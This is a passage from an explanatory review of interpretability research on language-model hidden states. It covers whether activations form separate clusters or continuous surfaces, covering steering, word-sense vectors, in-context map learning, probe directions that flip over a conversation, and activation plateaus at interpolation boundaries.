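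Two simpler methods, stating the topic in the prompt and steering with a method trained on labelled examples, changed the topic better than either. The region method's text was also slightly less fluent on average. In a trial on Gemma, its mean score was 0.24 out of 2, so many centres had little useful effect. The mean fell to 0.124 when the team added the centre to the hidden state instead of moving the hidden state towards it. This suggests that the centres work as locations rather than as directions.

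Steering thus provides some evidence that a hidden state's position affects the completion, but not that there are gaps between the regions. Moving a hidden state towards the average of many food-related states should make food words more likely even if there is a gradual transition between those states and others.

### Numbers from a bell curve

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used numbers because ordinary text has no known parameter that varies smoothly. They prompted Llama 3.2 with sequences such as "533,460,689,432", in which each number came from a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean and standard deviation, or spread, could take any value within a range. The model has one token for every integer from 0 to 999, so its next-number probabilities are easy to compare with the true distribution. The two closely matched after about 100 numbers.

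The hidden states came from the commas, where the model is about to predict a number. Because the current token was always a comma, differences between the states could come only from the earlier text.

The team varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 and kept the spread at 100. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. The states lay along a curve in order of their means. When the team varied the spread and kept the mean at 500, the states lay along a second curve. Both curves lie on a larger curved surface that covers all combinations of mean and spread. The team could not predict the rest of the surface by adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread, so the two parameters interact. The states of several OLMo and LFM models formed similar shapes.

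A probe trained to choose among the nine means was right for 87% of held-out states in the first layer and 99% in the last. This accuracy doesn't show that the nine groups are isolated from one another, because the means were 50 apart and the experiment included none in between.

Other results fit a continuous curve better. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 also worked on nearby pairs of means, but its accuracy fell for more distant pairs. If the states lay along a straight line, one direction should separate low from high means everywhere, whereas on a curve that direction changes along the way. The change was smooth here, as blending the probe vectors for 300 and 400 gave a good approximation to the one for 350. Sarfati and colleagues would not expect this of unordered categories such as cats, dogs and horses.

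### A change of source in mid-text

Sarfati and colleagues used the same set-up to study a sudden change in the text. They gave the model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The spread was 100 throughout. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. In activation space, the hidden states left one area, passed through points that gave very uncertain predictions, and settled in another area.

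The team compared the model with an observer who assumes that every number comes from one fixed normal distribution. By their formula, this observer would still expect a mean of about 392 and a spread of about 196 after 300 numbers from the new source. The model adapted much faster, so it did not weight all earlier numbers equally. An observer who allowed for a change of source would be a fairer comparison.

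When the source alternated every 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster at later switches, and its hidden states took a more direct path between the two areas, so the two areas alone don't determine the path. Sarfati and colleagues tested only numbers, but a model might go through a similar period of uncertainty when a story moves from the nursery to the kitchen.

The curve also matters for steering. To shift predictions from a mean of 300 to 500, one can start at the average last-layer state for 300 and move halfway along a straight line to the average for 700. The predicted mean reached 500, but the straight path left the curve and the predictions were too spread out. Following the curve through the average states for intermediate means kept the spread close to 100. A path based on how the probes' directions change also kept the spread steady, but only between 300 and 500.

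So the point halfway between two hidden states does not necessarily produce a prediction halfway between theirs. Park and colleagues' straight line from "Paris" to "Berlin" is an example. Likewise, averaging a state for the rhyme reading of "lamb" with one for the meal reading might not produce a prediction split between the two.

### Islands or patches

The regions that Shafran and colleagues found are compatible with the surface that Sarfati and colleagues found. A mixture model can cover a curved surface with overlapping, nearly flat patches. Neighbouring patches would then often share a theme, as many of the regions did.

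A mixture model also returns regions whether or not the data have gaps. If points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and K-means is set to find two clusters, it puts the centres at 0.25 and 0.75 and the border at 0.5. The points 0.49 and 0.51 then belong to different clusters, even though they are much closer together than 0.01 and 0.49, which belong to the same one. K-means would divide the same points into four clusters if it were set to find four.

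A high responsibility does not show that there is a gap either. Take two equally common regions on a line, with centres at 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. At 2, each region has a responsibility of 0.5. At 3, the region centred on 4 has a responsibility of 0.98. At 20, its responsibility is practically 1, though the point is 16 standard deviations from its centre and fits neither region. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that an activation unlike those in the training text may be assigned to the nearest region even if no region describes it well.

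Some clustering methods can leave points out. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compares two methods on sentences of reasoning from gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, about moves in a small grid world. The vector for each sentence was the average of its activations. K-means put every sentence into one of 12 clusters, while HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups separated by sparser space, left out 77.1% of the sentences as noise.

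Most of those sentences, then, were not in a clearly separate group. This doesn't prove that they form a continuous surface, because density is hard to estimate in the 100 dimensions this analysis used. The K-means clusters also had little relation to the sentences' functions, such as describing the grid or working out a move. Their agreement with the function labels was 0.131, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

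The same hidden states can be described both as clusters and as points on a curved surface. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states in GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models lie on a smooth, gently curved surface of about 15 to 22 dimensions, within spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. When projected into few dimensions, the same states form clusters, which become more distinct in later layers.

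### Seven days in a circle

Fitting a shape to hidden states cannot by itself show whether they form separate clusters. That requires searching for texts whose hidden states lie between the supposed clusters. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran such a search for the days of the week in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Earlier researchers had found that the average activations for the seven days lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, and had drawn a smooth closed curve through them. The fitting procedure, not data, determines the curve's path between the days.

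The team analysed about 33,000 web excerpts that ended in the name of a day, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. In a two-dimensional plot, the circle at first looked filled in. Activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text had shifted all seven days together, which hid the gaps.

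They also looked for texts that might belong in the gaps, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They recorded the activation at the full stop and varied how strongly the sentence favoured one day. As the balance became more even, most activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved 21–27% closer to the centre, rather than moving around the circle towards the other day. If rhyme and meal behaved like this, the hidden state for an ambiguous text would look like a weaker version of one reading. An average over many such states could still fall between the two readings, where few individual states lie.

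Varying the time of day also left gaps between neighbouring days. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In prompts that asked for a departure time, moving the activation halfway to the next day along the curve changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation along the curve in an early layer changed the model's output in steps rather than smoothly.

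For weekdays, islands fit better than a continuous ring, but Gupta and colleagues point out that a concept with only seven values may be especially likely to produce separate states. The means in the number experiment could vary continuously. "Rhyme" and "meal" are separate categories like the days, but the evidence for one or the other can be stronger or weaker, so neither experiment settles what to expect for the lamb example.

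### Other reasons for clusters

If hidden states from many rhyme and meal completions form two clusters, the simplest explanation may be that the completions use different words. Each of the seven weekday clusters also corresponds to a different token, as do many of Gemma's regions. One way to control for this is to compare states at the same token, as Sarfati and colleagues did with commas and as studies of word senses do with ambiguous words.

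Position can have a similar effect. If the meal completions are longer, their hidden states come from later in the text on average. In the grid-world analysis, one cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model's preferred move became final. To account for timing, the researchers checked sentences at matching positions, and the cluster contained 5.9% of those. The remaining 8.2 points are a better measure of the cluster's link with the decision.

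Frequent contexts also have more influence on where a mixture model's regions go, because the model is fitted to make all its training activations probable. A famous rhyme might get its own region, while a completion about mint sauce shares one with other text about dinner. This difference could come solely from how often each text appears in the sample.

A few dimensions with large values can also dominate distances. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state depends on its position in the text and the second on its topic. Two rhyme states at (100, 1) and (60, 1) are 40 apart, but a meal state at (100, −1) is only 2 away from the first. Clustering by distance would group these states by position rather than topic. In a real example, from Gupta and colleagues' prompts with clock times, the direction of greatest variation mostly encoded the hour, and the circle of weekdays appeared only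 in the second and third directions.

Plots can make gaps look more important than they are. For example, two groups in 4,096 dimensions might each have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, with centres that are 4 apart in just one. On a plot that uses this dimension as an axis, the groups barely overlap. In the full space, two points from the same group are typically about 90.5 apart and two from different groups about 90.6, so a point's nearest neighbours would come from both groups in similar numbers. Plots made with t-SNE or UMAP are even harder to interpret. These methods are designed to keep near neighbours together, and the width of the gaps between groups on the plot has little meaning.

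The risk is greatest when a researcher uses the labels "rhyme" and "meal" to choose the axes. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any two groups of up to 4,097 points in total, even if the points were assigned to the groups at random. Such a separation is evidence only if it also holds for completions that the researcher did not use to choose the axes.

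## The same words in different contexts

Rhyme and meal completions might form two clusters only because they use different words. A stricter comparison keeps the current word fixed and varies only the text before it. Both runs then start with the same vector at that word, so any difference in later layers must come from the earlier text, through attention. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) makes use of this in Llama-3.1-8B, where the vectors entering the first layer contain no information about the story a person is reading, while the layer-20 vectors depend on all the preceding words.

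### A matched test for "had"

In "Mary had a little lamb", "had" means "owned" in the rhyme and "ate" at dinner. To compare the two, a researcher could put different openings before the same words:

- From the nursery book: Mary had a little lamb
- From the restaurant review: Mary had a little lamb

If both openings have the same number of tokens, "had" comes at the same position in both and after the same name. The researcher would compare the vectors at "had" layer by layer. This pair is only an illustration, but it shows which controls the design needs.

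The two vectors will almost surely differ, because Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem applies to any two different texts. The test therefore needs many openings of each kind, to check whether two nursery openings give closer vectors than a nursery opening and a restaurant opening do. A probe trained on some openings should also work on the others. Otherwise it may only have learned to detect the word "restaurant".

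Even then, the vector at "had" might contain only the general topic. Comparing the shift at "had" with the shift at "Mary" would help, since "Mary" means the same in both texts. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) attempts a similar separation for a pattern in word vectors that depends jointly on the word and its class. It predicts the pattern from the state just before the word appears, which accounted for 8–21% of the pattern. The rest required processing the word itself.

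The design also works for completions of a single prompt. They share one vector at "had", but they may use the same word later. For example, we can compare the vector at "was" in "its fleece was" with the one in "its gravy was".

### Word senses in BERT

Early evidence came from BERT, a Google model that reads a sentence in both directions rather than predicting the next word. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word and plotted the word's vectors with UMAP. The vectors for "die" formed a separate cluster for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, they were roughly in order of how many people died.

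UMAP can exaggerate gaps, so the team's numerical test is better evidence. They averaged BERT's vectors for each sense of a word in hand-labelled text, then assigned each new occurrence of the word to the nearest average. This method scored 71.1 on F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100), compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense. Accuracy rose from layer to layer. The improvement is modest, and a nearest-average method can succeed even when there is no gap between the senses.

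Coenen and colleagues also changed the context directly, by joining pairs of sentences with "and". The sentences in each of the 25,096 pairs used the same word in different senses, such as "went" for travelling to London and for lying down. In the last layer, joining them raised the share of vectors closer to the wrong sense from 2.43% to 8.23%, so the added sentence had moved some vectors towards its own sense of the word. Joining a random sentence instead had no such effect.

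### Word senses in generative models

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied three models that predict the next word. They used about 160 pairs of sentences with words like "bank", whose meanings are unrelated, and about 90 pairs with words like "mouse", whose meanings are related. They measured the cosine distance between the two vectors for the same word, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. These are the distances for words with unrelated meanings (means for GPT-2, medians for the others):

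| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers. But when Scott and colleagues applied the readout matrix to each layer, the resulting predictions differed most in the late layers.

This is possible because cosine distance ignores a vector's length. In the earlier toy example, (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine distance of 0.2, and so do (20, 10) and (10, 20). The KL divergence, which measures how much two predictions differ, is 0.42 for the first pair and about 10 for the second. Normalising the vectors before the readout would remove this effect, but the readout would still give some directions more weight than others, while cosine distance treats all directions equally.

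The sentences are a weaker test of word sense than they look. One pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". A left-to-right model has read only "The" before it reaches "bank" in the first sentence, so the vector for "bank" cannot contain anything about the river. As a control, the team measured how far "cat" moved between "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers the median was 0.223, well below the 0.546 for words with two meanings. But the two cat sentences contain the same words, while the two bank sentences have little in common. A better control would compare two very different sentences that use "bank" in the same sense.

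The team also swapped the word's vector between sentences. After swaps in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector. Much of this follows from the architecture, because the final layer's vector at a position determines the prediction there. The middle-layer result is more informative: the match was still 66–79% for words with unrelated meanings. However, the paper illustrates this test with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These sentences are identical up to "bank", so they have the same vector there and swapping it would change nothing. The effects must come from pairs that differ before the word, or from swaps at a later position.

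Other studies differ on which layers separate senses best. According to the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that information about word meaning peaked around layers 6–8 of the 32 in Llama-2. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe at each layer of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to identify the 1,000 most frequent senses. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and partly recovered in later ones. Such a probe can do well in early layers by identifying the word and predicting its usual sense, so its accuracy may not reflect the distance between two senses of one word. Researchers would have to find the best layer for separating rhyme from meal for each model and measure.

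### When the clue comes after the word

In "Mary had a little lamb with mint sauce", the phrase "with mint sauce" suggests that "had" means "ate". A left-to-right model computes its vectors at "had" and "lamb" before it reads that phrase and can't revise them, so if it interprets "had" as "ate", it has to represent that interpretation at "with", "mint" and later positions.

Psychologists study how readers use clues that come late in a sentence with garden-path sentences, which at first suggest a wrong reading. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" seems to be the object of "hunted" until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause.

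BERT can revise the vectors of earlier words if it reprocesses the whole text after each new word. *When Only Time Will Tell* (2024) found that, in temporarily ambiguous sentences, the first verb's vector initially moved away from its final value, then turned towards it one token after the second verb. GPT-2's vectors stay fixed as words are added, so the study could only measure how far they were from the vectors in an unambiguous version of the sentence.

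A single vector may contain traces of both readings before the clue arrives. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to find the features that determine which reading a model prefers. Many of these features concerned grammar, though some reflected irrelevant shortcuts. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, notes that the small models in that study had features for both readings.

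To find out which reading influences the text that follows, Ding compared the garden-path sentence with a version that has a comma after "hunted", which makes the deer a subject from the start. The words "the deer" appear in both, but their vectors encode different grammatical roles. A linear probe trained to distinguish objects from subjects in sentences without a comma also worked in sentences with one, with 96–99% accuracy in all seven models tested.

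To measure the effect on later text, Ding placed a new fragment after each sentence and calculated

L = log P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

A higher L means that the model more strongly expects the baby to be what the nurse washed. Missing commas and particular verbs could also change L, so Ding used versions with "slept", which can't take an object:

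effect = (L after "hunted" − L after "slept") − (L after "hunted," − L after "slept,")

The effect was positive in all 22 models and averaged 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of the object reading. That is 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer is the object. On 48 sets of sentences that Ding had set aside, the median was 0.36, which raises the odds by about 43%. So the rejected reading still influences what the model writes about a nurse and a baby.

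Ding then used activation patching to find where this influence comes from. Replacing the vectors at "the deer" with those from the comma version left 37% of the effect on average, and almost none in the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the vectors at "ran into the woods" left all of it. Those later vectors instead lower the model's surprisal at another garden-path sentence. The two readings therefore affect later text from different positions.

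Explicit corrections don't remove the influence of earlier text either. After "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", the word "Thursday" still influenced predictions in eight of nine models. It made the odds of the wrong day about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in a text where Thursday was the day of a dinner. In six of the nine models, this influence passed through positions after the first statement, including the correction itself.

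If a model starts the nursery rhyme and then switches to writing about dinner, the rhyme reading could remain available in the hidden states at the earlier words. A plot of only the latest hidden state would not show it.

### Familiar words on an invented map

Context can also rearrange the vectors of a whole set of words. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on an invented map, for example a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on the map, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list of words. At regular points in the list, they averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages with PCA.

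As the list got longer, the averages came to form the grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the averages came to form the ring. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by about layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as on the invented ring.

The team measured the fit with a quantity called Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbours on the map:

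E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" are in a row on the map. If their vectors are at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2, counting each pair once. If "car" and "bird" swap vectors, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5. If all the words had the same vector, the energy would be zero, but the plots show that the vectors are not all the same.

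The energy fell as the model read more of the list and reached its minimum shortly before next-word predictions began to improve rapidly. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, unlike that of a model that simply copies a neighbour of the current word once that word has appeared earlier in the list. By the team's formula, such a model should already be right about 87% of the time after 100 words on a map of 50 words.

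A simpler process could still produce some of the grid. In a random walk, the word before "car" is always one of its neighbours. If attention copies a little of the previous word's vector into the current one, the vectors for neighbours such as "apple" and "car" each pick up some of the other. Averaged over many steps, neighbours' vectors become more alike even if the model has no representation of the whole map.

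In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of explanation with walks that mixed two maps. At intermediate mixtures, the model represented both maps at once, in separate sets of dimensions, which is hard to explain by copying alone. Patching late-layer activations from one run into another transferred the preference for one map almost completely. They conclude that the model probably both infers the structure and copies recent transitions.

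The old arrangement can remain alongside the new one. When Park, Lee and colleagues put the days of the week on a scrambled ring, the model predicted the next day on the ring well once it had enough context. But the two main directions of variation still showed the days in calendar order. The scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth directions, so a plot of only the first two would have missed the structure that mattered for the task.

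A clear arrangement also doesn't mean that the model can use it elsewhere. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in three Gemma models and one OLMo model. The models reliably predicted a valid next word if they could continue the walk directly. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer after a few formatting tokens, although the word vectors fitted the map equally well.

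In a second task, the models saw examples of a rule such as "go two steps down" and had to apply it to a new word. Their accuracy was about 40% on a four-by-four grid, but some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. The words' vectors also fitted the map less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the learned arrangement largely inert, meaning the information is present but has little effect on the new task.

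### When a direction changes its meaning

To detect a reading, researchers usually find a direction or boundary in some texts and then apply it to others. This works only if the direction or boundary means the same thing in both sets of texts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They asked the model yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers and recorded the hidden state at "Yes" or "No". This let them compare the same question and answer word after different conversations.

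They trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Their measure is the margin:

margin = sum over questions of (probe score of the factual answer − probe score of the non-factual answer)

If a factual answer scores 3 and a non-factual one scores −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, to −1 and −6, the question still adds 5. Because an equal shift leaves the margin unchanged, a negative margin means that the non-factual answers now score higher, on balance, than the factual ones.

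The first test was a short conversation in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave wrong answers to two questions. The margin became negative even for questions that were not in the conversation. A direction for ethical answers also flipped, and both results held in Qwen3 14B too.

The probe might have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the team added opposite-day examples to its training. It then had to identify factual answers whether or not the model was meant to give them. The team next had Gemma process a scripted conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it makes claims about chakras and finally calls itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about each conversation's topic.

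The model's own answers changed too. This table gives the percentage that were factual, by the researchers' labels:

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The results were similar with a conversation that Gemma had actually taken part in. In a scripted argument between two AIs, the representation switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories, which were clearly fictional, changed it much less. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. In the largest model, it appeared in every layer where the probe worked reliably, starting about a third of the way up.

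Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing. Alternatively, the probe may have detected something that usually goes with factuality, such as what the current speaker would assert, rather than factuality itself. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but either way the label "factual" is unreliable outside the contexts used to train the probe.

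Steering can go wrong in the same way. The main probe used states recorded after the answer, so the team trained another probe on the token before the answer and steered along its direction. Without a conversation, this made "yes" more likely, as intended. After the chakras conversation, it made "yes" less likely for questions about chakras, but it worked much the same for the consciousness questions before and after the conversation.

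A border between rhyme and meal could fail in a new context in two ways. First, a context such as a cookbook might shift every hidden state towards the meal side, so that even a quoted nursery rhyme crossed the border. Subtracting the average shift could correct this, as it did when Gupta and colleagues recovered the seven weekday clusters. Second, the two readings might swap sides, as the answers about chakras did. Subtracting an average wouldn't correct that, so the researcher would need labelled examples from the new context to find out which side corresponded to which reading.

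## Testing for boundaries between regions

A probe or clustering method always returns a border, even if the model's behaviour doesn't change there. A more direct test moves a hidden state from one naturally occurring value to another in small steps and records the output at each step. If the model has stable regions, the output should barely change at first and then change suddenly at a boundary.

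### From one hidden state to another

Janiak and colleagues ran this test on two prompts at a time. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt after the first layer, and called the two vectors A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt again, but replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the vector is A, at 0.5 it is halfway to B, and at 1 it is B. All other positions keep the vectors of the first prompt.

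Let F(X) be the last-layer vector that results from inserting X. The output distance is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

Dividing it by d(1) gives a curve that starts at 0% and ends at 100%. The table shows two typical shapes, with invented numbers.

| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight curve | 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Flat-jump-flat curve | 0% | 0% | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

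In the second row, nearly all the change happens between 0.4 and 0.6, where the curve has a slope of 4.8, compared with 1 for the straight line. This suggests that A and B lie in two stable regions with one boundary between them.

Janiak and colleagues take a straight curve to mean that A and B probably share a region. A straight curve is weaker evidence than a jump, because dividing by d(1) hides the total change in output. A network with no stable regions would also produce a straight curve.

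Whether a test shows a jump also depends on which output the researcher measures. In the earlier toy example, the probabilities change gradually as the point moves from (2, 1) to (1, 2), but the most probable token switches at the midpoint. A researcher who recorded only the most probable token would see a jump and miss the gradual change.

### "Very" and "in", "mist" and "dust"

The first examples came from Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. One dissimilar pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" replacing "very". The model's top predictions were "quiet" and "a", respectively. The curve for this pair was flat, jumped, and was flat again. The curve was nearly straight for a similar pair, "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same text with "dust" replacing "mist". Two more pairs of each kind gave comparable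 results. In the dissimilar pairs, the gap between the logits of the two top predictions changed in much the same way as d(α), so the jump also appeared in the model's predictions.

The prompts in each of these pairs differ only in their last token, so their hidden states at all earlier positions are identical, and inserting B exactly reproduces the run on the second prompt. Two completions of the lamb prompt, such as "Mary had a little lamb with" and "Mary had a little lamb its", would fit this design. But a jump between them would show only that the model treats "with" and "its" differently, which it could do without distinguishing meals from rhymes more broadly.

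The researchers chose the similar and dissimilar pairs by hand. They counted "pages of" and "pages in" as similar, and "call her" and "call him" as dissimilar, though the last two are close in meaning. The model predicted "mom" after "call her" and a full stop after "call him". The pairs that jumped may therefore differ mainly in which words can follow, the same property that grouped contexts in Zhao and colleagues' theory.

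A larger test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. In this test, inserting B, the end of the path, does not reproduce the second prompt's run, because the nine earlier positions still hold vectors from the first prompt.

In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, while pairs with a slope above 10 had different last tokens. One low-slope pair was "And when the" (preceded by a verse number) and "a year since, how much I am in the". These two texts have little in common except "the", so the shared last token is a better explanation for the low slope than shared meaning. After one layer, the vector at "the" has passed through a single attention block, so it probably still reflects mainly the word itself. Janiak and colleagues, however, see this pattern as support for a link between stable regions and meaning.

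The nursery-book and restaurant-review versions of "Mary had a little lamb" both end in "lamb", so interpolating between them after the first layer would probably give a nearly straight curve. This wouldn't show that the two readings share a region, since later layers could still get information from the openings through attention. Interpolating in a middle layer would be a better test. Janiak and colleagues tried this in the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle.

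### Size, training and linear pieces

The experiments covered two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and three Qwen2 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, the median curve was sharper in larger models. It also sharpened with training. Randomly initialised OLMo models gave nearly straight curves, and the jump developed as they processed more text. The sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B.

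A sharper median curve could mean that existing boundaries had become steeper, or that new boundaries had appeared and separated more pairs. To investigate, the team took the plane through three hidden states and coloured each point by how closely its output resembled the outputs of those three states. During training, the colours changed from a smooth gradient to solid patches with narrow borders. In some planes, a patch seemed to split in two.

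Larger Qwen2 models showed less difference between the similar and dissimilar pairs. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If every word eventually had its own region, a researcher would learn no more from the region than from the word.

The stable-region paper reports similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Most of Gemma-2-2B's clusters were narrow in the unsupervised maps by Shafran and colleagues, so a model may have tight clusters without sharp boundaries in its output. But the stable-region paper doesn't say which Gemma model was the exception. A workshop poster of the same work, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), calls the experiments preliminary.

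The team also compared stable regions with polytopes, the regions of input space on which a network is linear. In the simplest networks, each unit is either on or off, and the output is a linear function of the input until a unit switches, which marks the start of a new polytope. The last layer of Qwen2-0.5B has 4,864 such units, called gates. Hundreds or thousands of them changed sign between the two ends of an interpolation, while the output usually jumped only once. Stable regions therefore seem to be much larger than polytopes, though no one has measured the size of stable regions or counted them.

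### Plateaus in GPT-2

The idea came from an experiment on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. In *Interim research report* (July 2024), Heimersheim and Mendel described "activation plateaus" around the model's hidden states. They took the hidden state after the first layer at the last token of a ten-token text and rotated it in a random direction. The next-token distribution barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started instead from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real hidden states, the distribution began to change immediately.

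The comparison with random vectors is essential because they plotted KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in logits. If two tokens are equally likely and the gap between their logits grows by 0.1, the divergence is 0.00125. If the gap grows by 0.2, the divergence is four times as large. A KL curve therefore starts flat even if the logits change at a steady rate. The straight-line distance that Janiak and colleagues used doesn't have this problem.

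Heimersheim and Mendel expected plateaus because networks may store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, in which features interfere slightly with one another. A network that works this way would need to suppress small amounts of noise, which should produce plateaus. But training on ordinary text also rewards a model for giving steady predictions when unimportant details vary, and that could produce plateaus without superposition. Heimersheim and Mendel also warn that the result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely when it receives unusual vectors.

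A second, less certain finding was that moving a hidden state towards another real one seemed to change the output sooner than moving it in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later concluded that the comparison was flawed, because the random directions were made partly by subtracting the original hidden state. Heimersheim said in a note added to the first report that he was less confident in this result.

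Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, compared the plateaus around real hidden states, random vectors and synthetic vectors built from features found by a sparse autoencoder. They moved each starting vector towards a random vector and counted the steps until the last-layer vector had moved by 20 units. Plateaus were flattest around real hidden states. They were less pronounced around synthetic vectors, even when those vectors matched real states in how common their features were and the angles between those features. These statistics therefore do not fully account for the plateaus around real states.

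### How layers build a plateau

In the October 2025 forum post *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle traced the jump through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large by recording the vectors after every layer. Each layer flattened the two plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Interpolating later in the network left fewer layers to do this, and the curves were smoother. This could explain the smoother curves at layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B.

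A network can have a sharp boundary even if no single layer does. If each layer makes the middle of the curve 1.5 times as steep, six layers make it 1.5⁶ ≈ 11 times as steep, enough to exceed the slope of 10 in the earlier experiment. Part of the effect of model size may therefore come from depth, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16.

To find out which blocks caused the plateaus, Shinkle fixed the output of either the attention blocks or the feedforward blocks at its average over all interpolation steps. Fixing the attention blocks had little effect, but fixing the feedforward blocks removed the plateaus. The plateaus also appeared in a version of GPT-2 Large without its usual normalisation. Near the boundary, the feedforward blocks were more sensitive to their input, and more of their units switched on or off per unit of distance. A boundary between stable regions may therefore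 be a place where many boundaries between linear pieces lie close together.

Shinkle's post seems to be the only study from 2025 or 2026 devoted to these plateaus. No one appears to have repeated the interpolation test on a model released in those years. The closest result is from Gupta and colleagues, who moved weekday activations along a curve in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, and found that the output changed in steps.

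### Points that no text produces

A text's last token cannot be half "very" and half "in", so a text is very unlikely to produce exactly the vector halfway between them. The jump may therefore show how a model handles vectors that do not occur in ordinary use.

Length is one way in which a midpoint can be unnatural. If two vectors have length r and the cosine between them is c, their midpoint has length

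r √((1 + c) / 2)

Giglemiani and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.42 between real GPT-2 activations, relative to a central reference point. At that cosine, the midpoint of a straight line between two activations is about 16% closer to the reference point than either end. Shinkle avoided this shortening by interpolating along an arc and adjusting the length at each step, and still found the plateaus. But an activation with the right length can still point in an unnatural direction. Similarly, steering number predictions along a straight line took the activations off the curve of real states.

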